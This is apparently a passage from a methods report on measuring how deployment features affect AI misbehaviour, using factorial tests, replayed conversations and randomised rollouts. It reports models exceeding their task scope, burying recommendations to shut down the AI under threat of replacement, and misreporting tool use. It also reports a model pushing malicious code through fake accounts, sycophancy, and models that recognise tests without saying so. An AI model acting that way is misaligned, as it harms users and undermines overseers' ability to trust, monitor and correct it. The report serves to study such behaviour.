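AI agents make it easy to run many analyses, which helps with these checks but also makes it easier to search for a preferred answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected 4,946 analyses from four language models on three datasets, including the red-card data. They told some agents to doubt the hypothesis and others to look for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking instructions, depending on the dataset. Excluding the third of analyses that an AI auditor rejected narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

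Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that beliefs had a larger effect than Bertran and colleagues did. They assigned opposing beliefs to agents but told all of them to use their best statistical judgement. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first but diverged with each round. On a question about immigration and support for welfare, the gap between them reached 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The long search probably explains the larger effect.

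Reading the final reports would not reveal the problem, since 86% passed an AI review for major errors. Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents run and log many analyses. Of the human teams' immigration results, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. A low m-value is a reason to ask how the analyst got the result, but it does not show that the result is wrong. For example, an analyst who corrected for the archive's retention rule would be an outlier if most others overlooked it.

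AI agents also share habits. When Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents a question about market efficiency, every agent based on Claude Opus chose one type of measure and 87% of those based on Claude Sonnet chose another. Across the study's six questions, no agent used a method that 58% of human teams had used. Reviewing each other's work barely reduced the agents' disagreement, and when shown highly rated reports, they mostly copied them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running the same analysis many times with models from at least two providers. A company that does this should keep every run, including those with unwelcome results.

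### Deciding the analysis in advance

Preregistration makes selective reporting harder. Before seeing the results, the analyst files a dated plan that states the feature and its alternative, the outcome, the causal graph, the adjustment set, the sample, the model and the list of specifications. Okubo suggests registering all the rival graphs, including the least favourable one that someone could reasonably defend.

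The plan needs this much detail because agents with opposing beliefs can reach different results even when researchers fix the quantity to estimate in advance, as Miao and colleagues found. If an AI agent carries out the analysis, the plan should also include its instructions. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish prompts just as they publish code and data.

Incident analysts have an extra difficulty because they have often read about the incidents before they write a plan. They can develop the analysis on past incidents and test it on the next quarter's. If incidents are too rare to wait for, a colleague can hide which sessions had the feature until the analyst has settled the definitions and exclusions. Analysts may still depart from the plan when they find a mistake, as long as they explain why and report both the planned and the revised results.

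Preregistration limits the analyst's freedom to choose an analysis because it gives a convenient answer. It does not correct a wrong causal graph, and a preregistered analysis of the biased archive would still be biased.

### Reporting a fragile result

A fragile result can still be useful if readers can see what it depends on. The table shows how the company might report its estimate for approval. Any results not given in the examples above are invented. A report based on causal discovery should also say how often each important edge recurred, which settings were tried and which algorithms found the edge.

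| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How would requiring human approval change the risk of confirmed harm per session, compared with no approval? |
| Main estimate | Risk ratio 0.50, with a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.94 that allows for repeated sessions from 40 customers |
| Plan | Filed before the analyst saw which sessions had approval; no departures |
| Specifications | All 32 risk ratios are below 1, from 0.45 to 0.90; counting near misses raises them most |
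| Rival graphs | 0.50 if only stakes affect both approval and harm; 0.60 if the user's experience does too |
| Hidden confounding | E-value 3.41 for the estimate and 1.32 for the upper end of the interval; stakes, a known confounder, are stronger than either |
| Negative control | Customers with approval also have 30% fewer unrelated outages |
| Conclusion | Sessions with approval have fewer incidents than similar sessions without it. Approval may cause part of the difference, but these data cannot show how much. |
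| Decision | Keep approval where it is in use, and do not assume that extending it would halve incidents |
| Next step | Assign approval at random in a set of low-stakes sessions |

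## Controlled tests that vary deployment features

The company's estimate for human approval was fragile because customers chose whether to use it. In a controlled test, researchers set the deployment features themselves, run an AI system through a prepared scenario many times, and count how often it misbehaves.

The simplest controlled test changes one deployment feature. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with a limited scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the model went beyond that scope and completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, the model did this substantially less often. If nothing else changed, the added instruction caused the drop. The test does not show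 whether the instruction would work as well with other permissions, or whether changing another feature would have helped more.

### Varying several features at once

A factorial test varies several features at once, setting each by an independent random draw in every run. Nothing about the task can influence the features, so there are no back-door paths to block, and an ordinary regression of the outcome on the features estimates their effects without an adjustment set. Because no randomised feature affects another, the regression also avoids the Table 2 problem. Every coefficient describes a total effect, provided the analyst leaves out mediators such as the number of tool calls.

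A factorial test also needs fewer runs than changing one feature at a time. Suppose the company can do 800 runs to test narrower permissions, an instruction about scope, and a confirmation prompt before destructive commands. If it changes one feature at a time, it splits the runs equally between a baseline and three variants, and estimates each effect by comparing 200 runs with 200. In a factorial test, it runs each of the eight combinations 100 times. Half of the 800 runs have narrow permissions and half have broad ones, so it can compare 400 runs with 400, and it can do the same for the other two features. Changing one feature at a time would take 1,600 runs to reach the same precision. For k features with two settings each and equal groups, it takes (k + 1) / 2 times as many runs as a factorial test, which is 6.5 times as many for 12 features.

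Changing one thing at a time can also miss interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the setting of another. Here are some invented rates of harmful actions:

| | With scope instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 2% | 4% |
| Broad permissions | 4% | 20% |

A researcher who starts from the safest combination and changes one feature at a time finds that each change adds 2 points, and would expect about 6% to 8% with both changes, but the true figure is 20%. A researcher who starts from the riskiest combination finds that either fix alone removes 16 points, although the two together remove only 18. Both researchers measured correctly, but they would disagree about how much permissions matter.

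When features interact, the average effect of one feature depends on the mix of settings in the test. If half the runs have the scope instruction, broad permissions add 9 points on average. If 90% have it, as might be true of the company's real sessions, broad permissions add 3.4 points. Reporting the effect of permissions separately with and without the instruction is better, but takes more data. In a balanced test, the standard error of an interaction (the difference between the two effects) is twice that of an average effect, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many runs.

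### Twelve factors and 23 models

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), also from the UK institute, reports the largest factorial test of unwanted AI behaviour so far. The test used 11 simulated workplaces, called environments, where a language model could act against people's wishes. In one, a model that sorts a chief executive's messages could bury a recommendation to discontinue the AI. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert. The paper calls such acts unsanctioned behaviour rather than misalignment because a model may have harmless reasons for them. GPT-5 judged whether each run contained the behaviour defined for that environment.

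The researchers varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals:

- whether the system prompt gave the model a goal;
- whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted;
- whether the model faced replacement or some other threat;
- whether someone would review its actions;
- whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything;
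- whether its reasoning was said to be private.

The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date of the scenario. The factors allow about 7.4 million combinations, so the researchers drew each factor's value at random for each run instead of trying every combination. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted this logistic model:

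P(unsanctioned behaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors, and each function c gives one number for each value of its factor. The intercept b sets the baseline. When the analysis covers several models or environments, each model-environment pair has its own intercept. For example, if b is −3, the baseline rate is 4.7%, and a factor value with c = 0.69 doubles the odds and raises the rate to 9.1%.

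The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting that goal against people's wishes, telling it to avoid misaligned actions, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. The last two are instructions that a deployer can add to a system prompt in minutes. Whether the act would succeed had only a small effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models were not mainly driven by consequences. They add that the models may have missed the cues about success, which were subtler than the several paragraphs on goal conflict.

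Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by how much each improved the statistical model's fit. Suppose the strategic factors alone raise the log-likelihood by 60, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 when added first and 50 when added after the others, for an average of 55, or 55% of the total. In the real data, the strategic factors' share was slightly over half, and it was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. The researchers say it is unclear what to infer from these numbers. A different list of factors, or less precise versions of the same ones, would have given a different split.

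The direction of the effects is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted the model separately to each of the 253 pairs of model and environment. Where goal instructions or goal conflict had a statistically significant effect, it went in the predicted direction 92% of the time. This is good evidence that these two factors tend to increase unsanctioned behaviour in scenarios of this kind. However, the 92% figure leaves out the many pairs where such behaviour was too rare to show an effect. GPT-5, for instance, never misbehaved in 10 of the 11 environments, so its estimates come almost entirely from one.

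### Do more capable models act more strategically?

Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by capability and found no clear trend in how much strategic factors mattered. They note that the answer depends somewhat on the measure used to compare the two sets of factors, such as share, difference or ratio. The most consistent trend for a single factor was that more capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflict.

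Much of this trend comes from one environment, in which a director asks an AI assistant to email a colleague and raise objections to a purchase of computer chips. Not sending the email counts as unsanctioned behaviour. The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one they often asked the director to confirm first, which many employers would consider good judgement.

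The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without this environment and three others where the behaviour might be well meant. In the more capable half of the models, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller, and strategic factors explained less of the behaviour. Results for the less capable half barely changed. So a claim about how capable models respond to goal conflict depends heavily on whether asking for confirmation counts as misbehaviour, and random assignment can't settle that.

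The pooled analysis also assumes that each factor has the same effect on the odds in every environment, and the chip purchase shows that this can be badly wrong. A few exploratory tests found no significant interactions between factors, but this is weak evidence against them because detecting interactions takes a lot of data. For some pairs of AI model and environment, the researchers repeated the same combinations 30 times to see how much of the behaviour was predictable. A statistical model with extra details about each environment captured about half of the predictable part on average, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less. A company could use the study to choose which features to test in its own product, but it should not assume the effects will be the same size there.

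### Circular analysis

Well-trained models rarely misbehave in the first version of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior at first and had to keep changing their environments until some appeared. If researchers make these changes carelessly, they can produce a spurious effect.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models sabotage work when threatened with replacement. They write 40 versions of a scenario, all containing a threat, and run each 20 times. Suppose the true rate of sabotage is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. By luck, the worst version will probably show three or four cases in 20 runs. The researcher keeps that version, deletes the threat, runs it another 20 times, and sees about one case. The threat seems to have tripled or quadrupled the rate of sabotage, but the first count was high only by chance. This is circular analysis, because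 the researcher used the same results to choose the scenario and to measure the effect.

Rerunning the chosen version with the threat still in place would expose this mistake, but not a subtler one. The researcher may have found a wording that does produce more sabotage, but only in combination with the exact text of the threat. Almost any edit might then reduce the rate, including one that has nothing to do with threats.

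Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against both problems while tuning their environments. They judged each change by its average effect on random combinations of the 12 factors, rather than on the one combination they expected to be worst, and they also chose the models for these trials at random. They therefore kept a change only if it raised misbehaviour generally. Some factors also work as negative controls. For example, the name of the tag for the model's reasoning should have little effect, and it had little.

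The guard is imperfect because the random draws put goal conflict in 75% of runs. The researchers therefore learned more about how a change worked with conflict than without it, which could exaggerate the effect of conflict. They acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much. They are more concerned that environments tuned to produce misbehaviour may not resemble ordinary use.

### What a share of variance means

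*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varied the information a model receives before it answers. The researchers gave 34 openly available models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, producing 40,800 answers. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could lead to serious harm. The table gives averages across the models. "Overconfident" answers are risky wrong answers that stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the question.

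| Condition | Correct | High-risk errors | Overconfident risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Simple search of a reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step search and summary | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

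As in the hospital robot study, these comparisons cannot be confounded by differences in use, and they are useful to anyone choosing a set-up. The multi-step search gave more correct answers than the simple one but also more overconfident risky errors, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at accuracy.

Wind and colleagues then divided the variation in results among its sources. For each metric, they fitted a linear model to the 204 averages (34 models in six conditions), with terms for condition, model family and their interaction.

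| Source of variation | Correct | High-risk errors | Overconfident risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment condition | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Model family | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Family and condition together | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Remainder | 42% | 43% | 37% |

They conclude from this that deployment-level design "dominated model-level choices". The table supports a narrower claim, that condition accounted for more variation than family. The remaining variation is about as large as the share for condition, and it comes from differences between models in the same family, which ranged from ones small enough to run on a workstation to ones with hundreds of billions of parameters. Choosing a larger or newer model from a family is also a model-level choice.

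A share of variance also depends on which conditions the researchers include. Two of the six conditions use explanations that the clinician wrote knowing the correct answers, which Wind and colleagues describe as an upper bound that no hospital could deploy. Without those two conditions, the average rate of high-risk errors ranges only from 9.6% to 12.0%, and the variance between conditions falls by about 94%. Even if all the other variation stayed the same, condition would account for less than 5% of the total instead of 45%. Adding a condition with deliberately false evidence would probably raise the share again. A deployer needs to know the effect of switching from no search to simple search, which the share of variance doesn't show. That effect is 2.4 fewer high-risk errors per 100 questions, regardless of which other conditions are included.

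The absolute error rates are also uncertain because a second radiologist, who labelled the options without seeing the first set of labels, agreed on only 59.8% of the high-risk ones. This matters less for judging whether the explanations helped, since the same labels apply in every condition.

### Predicting behaviour by replaying real conversations

A company cannot use a scenario tuned to provoke sabotage to estimate how often sabotage will occur with its own users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour in ordinary use. The researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 with fixed instructions,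 checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

In tests on releases in the GPT-5 series, the method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only some of these behaviours. On that subset, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

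Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a rough forecast could achieve a high correlation because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. Williams and colleagues therefore used a harder test for GPT-5.4, comparing the simulation's predictions with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, though a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

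The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. A faithful simulation would have matched the rates seen in deployment. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

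Williams and colleagues designed the method to compare models, but a company could also use it to test deployment features. It could take real sessions up to the point where an agent is about to act, then regenerate the next step under each combination of broad or narrow permissions, with and without a scope instruction. This factorial test would use the company's own mix of tasks, so the company would not need to tune a scenario until something went wrong.

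Controlled tests are harder to run on agents because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an untested system act on live ones could cause the harm being studied. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a judge model tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

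Replaying conversations also misses rare events. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. And since the method regenerates only the next reply, it doesn't show how users would react to that reply.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with public data. Using WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

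### Recognising a test

Even a well-designed factorial test may give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. For replayed conversations, the rates on this and two other measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

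A model's recognition that it is being tested can mediate the effect of a deployment feature on its behaviour. In the propensity study, Claude Opus 4.5 voiced a suspicion that it was in a test or an artificial scenario in about 30% of the transcripts the researchers scanned. Goal conflict and threats raised the odds of suspicion in the Claude 4.5 models, at most roughly doubling them. Random assignment still gives the correct effect of goal conflict within the test, but some of that effect may pass through the model's suspicion, and that part would be missing in real use, where suspicion is rarer. Adjusting for voiced suspicion would not solve the problem, because voiced suspicion is an imperfect record of what the model has recognised, and other features of a run may affect both suspicion and behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how suspicion affects behaviour but found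 that their data provided little evidence about it.

Newer models may recognise tests more often while mentioning it less. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

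Models can suspect they are being tested without saying so, which means counts of voiced suspicion can be too low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar levels of voiced awareness in its safety tests and in real traffic, except in jailbreak tests. This is reassuring about the tests' realism, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention being tested.

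### Better training or better recognition?

During one of the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Later models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute publicly disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models recognised the test.

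Those who credit training can point out that recognising a test need not change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open models could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance. The researchers also reworded harmful requests to 35 models in four ways, for example by adding that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the response. Only 21 of the 140 changes in compliance were statistically significant. One of the 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant.

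Those who attribute the changes to recognition can reply that some were large. Presenting a request as hypothetical made one model comply 30 percentage points more often. Anthropic's audits of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also found signs that recognition had an influence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators examined the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It apparently had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

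Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. In experiments by Nayan and colleagues, models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in their original wording, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. These results fit poorly with their description of test results as an optimistic upper bound on safety, although a model may not believe a prompt saying that the situation is real.

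Neither side can establish its explanation by comparing older models with newer ones, because training and the ability to recognise tests changed together. Researchers would have to vary recognition separately, for example by adding realism as a factor in a factorial test and running each scenario in a more and a less test-like form. If goal conflict has the same effect in both forms, recognition is less likely to explain that effect. If goal conflict has an effect only in the more test-like form, researchers should not expect to see that effect in real use.

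Greater realism helps with only part of the problem. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes test awareness caused by an unconvincing environment from awareness caused by the task itself. Even in a perfect copy of a company's email system, a convenient chance to commit blackmail would look like a test. For tasks like these, researchers can try to alter the model's recognition of the test by changing its internal activity. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained a model to add certain annotations to its code only during evaluations. When they shifted its internal activity towards the pattern associated with deployment, it added them less often. Anthropic or the UK institute could apply the same intervention to the newer models in the disputed test. If the models began to attack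 outsiders again, recognition of the test would explain at least part of their improvement.

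## Randomised rollouts and natural experiments in live use

In a live trial, a company assigns a deployment feature at random among its real users and counts the incidents. There is no artificial test for the model to detect, and the mix of tasks is the one the company cares about. But the incidents harm real people, and measuring rare ones takes a very large trial.

### Sessions, users or customers

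A company testing whether human approval prevents incidents must first choose what to randomise. Randomising each session separately gives the most data, but one session can affect another (a spillover). If an approver rejects a user's commands on Monday, the user may write safer instructions on Tuesday in a session without approval, and the trial will understate the effect of approval. If users can see in advance which sessions have approval, they may save their riskiest jobs for the others, and the trial will overstate the effect.

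*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that flags doubtful chatbot replies, such as flattery or likely fabrications. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them. A user who changes their prompts this way will probably do so in chats without flags too, so a trial of such a tool should randomise users instead of chats.

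Colleagues also share files, habits and approvers, which is a reason to randomise whole customers. This contains most spillovers but requires a much larger trial, about six times the size with the clustering in the earlier example of 500 sessions per customer.

Whatever unit the company randomises, it should compare the groups as it assigned them. Some users will find a way round the approval step, and moving their sessions to the other group would bring back the self-selection that randomisation removed. The company should use the same monitors for both groups, and reviewers should not know which group a session came from.

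### How many sessions a trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of independent sessions needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the incident rates without and with the feature. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the difference if it exists.

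| Incident rate without the feature | Sessions per group if the feature halves the rate | Sessions per group if it cuts the rate by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 3.5 million |

In every row, detecting a halved rate takes about 70 incidents, roughly 47 without the feature and 23 with it. A company can therefore judge whether a trial is feasible by estimating how long it would take to record 70 incidents.

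### Stopping rules and withheld safeguards

A company watching its own trial will be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks clear. If it tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data comes in and stops at the first significant difference, a feature with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time. Requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each of the five tests lowers that risk to 5%.

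The company can reasonably stop the trial sooner for harm than for benefit. If the two groups are equal in size and approval has no effect, each incident is equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that the first six all fall in the group without approval is then 1 in 64. The company could decide in advance to stop if that happens, and have someone outside the product team keep the count.

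The case for withholding a safeguard from some users is strongest when nobody knows whether it works. Requiring users to approve an AI's actions, for example, slows them down, and they may stop reading what they approve. A company that imposes an untested safeguard on everyone is also experimenting on its users, but without a comparison group to learn from. The objections to withholding a safeguard are that most users never agreed to take part in an experiment and that some incidents cannot be undone.

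The company can often run a trial without removing protection from anyone. In its logs, nine in ten low-stakes sessions already run without approval, so it can add approval to a random half of those. With incident rates of 0.4% without approval and 0.2% with it, the trial would need about 11,700 sessions per group. High-stakes sessions have rates of 4% and 2%, so a trial there would need about 1,100 per group. Either trial would involve about 70 incidents, but they do less damage in low-stakes sessions, which is the reason to start there. However, approvers may behave differently when more depends on them, so the result may not carry over to high-stakes work.

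If the company can't leave any session unprotected, it can still compare two versions of the safeguard, such as requiring approval for every action and requiring it only for destructive ones.

### Near misses and other substitute outcomes

If near misses happen in 1 session in 100 and harm in 1 in 10,000, counting near misses instead of harm cuts the required sample from 470,000 sessions per group to 4,700. The smaller sample is useful only if a feature that reduces near misses also reduces harm.

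Whether a trial can count attempted dangerous commands as a substitute for harm depends on when the feature acts. An instruction about scope acts before the agent tries anything, so attempts are a sensible substitute. Human approval acts after the attempt. It could prevent every harmful action without changing the number of attempts, so a trial that counted attempts would show no benefit.

A substitute measure can also predict the real outcome without affecting it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org. Before the tool existed, a petition's length, reading level and range of vocabulary strongly predicted its success. Access to the tool raised all three, and the median petition grew by 54 words, or 49%. Yet the share of petitions that received a comment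 within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3). Perhaps committed campaigners used to write longer petitions and also promote them harder, in which case lengthening the text would not increase promotion.

OpenAI made a more serious mistake of this kind with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company A/B tested the new model against the previous version with a small number of users. The new model did well on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. But the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, so the company had trained the model partly to earn approval and then used approval to judge whether it was safe to release. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, the tendency to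 flatter users and endorse whatever they say.

Before using near misses as a substitute for harm, a company can check whether the features that reduced near misses in its earlier trials also reduced harm. This check needs several trials large enough to measure both, which few companies will have at first.

### A trial of chatbot use

Some comparisons in a randomised trial are not themselves randomised. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

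The revised version of October 2025 reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Only the first finding is based on random assignment, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more, and a bad week could increase both loneliness and use. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would not remove the influence of a bad week midway through.

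The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported advantages for voice that faded among heavy users. Splitting participants by use is risky even when the researchers assigned the voice at random. If an engaging voice keeps some people talking longer, heavy users in the voice group are different kinds of people from those in the text group, and comparing them is no longer a randomised comparison.

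The lack of significant effects does not show that voice and text are equally safe, because the trial could easily have missed a small difference. With roughly 327 people in each of the three groups, it could reliably detect differences between two groups only down to about 0.22 standard deviations, or somewhat lower after adjustment for starting values.

Researchers have to randomise use to learn whether use itself matters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. The one-day break was meant to make the control group feel they were taking part too, which reduces the risk that one group drops out more or guesses what the researchers hope to find. Loneliness fell by 0.10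 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.03). Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

This is better evidence that AI use affects loneliness than the association with time spent, although most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. It gives little support to the idea that each extra hour does more damage. The heaviest users should then have gained most from stopping, but self-reported daily use made no difference to the effect. People who had held an account for longer gained more, but account age was not randomised, so early adopters may differ in other ways.

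Participants also knew which group they were in, and had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the trial, but by then only 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the control group were still answering. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, that later figure is biased.

### How often adjustment matches a trial

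Advertising offers the closest large test on digital data of whether Fang and colleagues could have recovered the effect of time spent by adjusting for enough information about each user. Advertising platforms have run thousands of trials and also hold detailed records of the people who saw each advertisement.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) uses data from 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, which measured 1,673 outcomes. For each outcome, it sets the control group aside and tries to estimate the advertisement's effect by comparing users who saw it with eligible users who did not. It adjusts for more than 5,000 characteristics, either with double machine learning or by matching users with a similar estimated chance of seeing the advertisement. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of an action among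 those who saw it.

| Action | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning gave a result statistically indistinguishable from the trial's for 25% of outcomes, and matching for 11%. These percentages depend partly on sample size, because smaller samples give noisier estimates, which are harder to distinguish from the trial's. The medians are more informative, and they show that the typical adjusted estimate was several times too large.

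Adjustment with double machine learning still came closer to the trial result than the raw comparison did in about four cases out of five. It removed at least half of the bias in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of action. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) quotes earlier work by Gordon and others, which concluded that "even good data prove inadequate" for reliable estimates.

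Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement through rapid auctions that depend partly on each user's predicted response, and it does not keep a full record of those auctions. A company that assigns human approval by a written rule can avoid this problem by logging the rule's inputs. A company that lets users decide when to switch approval off has much the same problem as Facebook. The adjusted estimates were closer to the trial results when few people would have acted without the advertisement. The errors were still large in those cases, but the pattern is mildly encouraging for studying rare incidents.

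Sample size was also a problem in these experiments. The median experiment had 7.3 million users, but a quarter of the outcome comparisons had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift.

### Staggered rollouts

When a company cannot run a trial, the way it introduces a feature may still provide a comparison. Suppose it adds a confirmation prompt for European customers in March and for everyone else in June. From February to April, incidents in Europe fall from 12 to 9 per 10,000 sessions, while elsewhere they fall from 10 to 9. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the group that got the feature minus the change in the group that did not:

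(9 − 12) − (9 − 10) = −2 per 10,000 sessions

If Europe had more incidents all along, that would not bias this figure. The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the prompt, European incidents would have changed by the same amount as incidents elsewhere.

Corpus and colleagues used this design for Change.org's writing tool, which reached the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Petitions in Australia had followed similar trends to those in the other countries over the 65 weeks before any users had the tool. This supports the assumption but can't prove it, because an event in Australia during the eleven weeks could have affected petitions there. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, near the start of that period, so Corpus and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weighted combination of countries that included New Zealand and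 India, and got consistent results.

The researchers measured the effect of access to the tool because they could not reliably tell who had used it. They estimated that writers with access used it for over half of their petitions. A company deciding whether to launch a feature usually wants to know the effect of access anyway.

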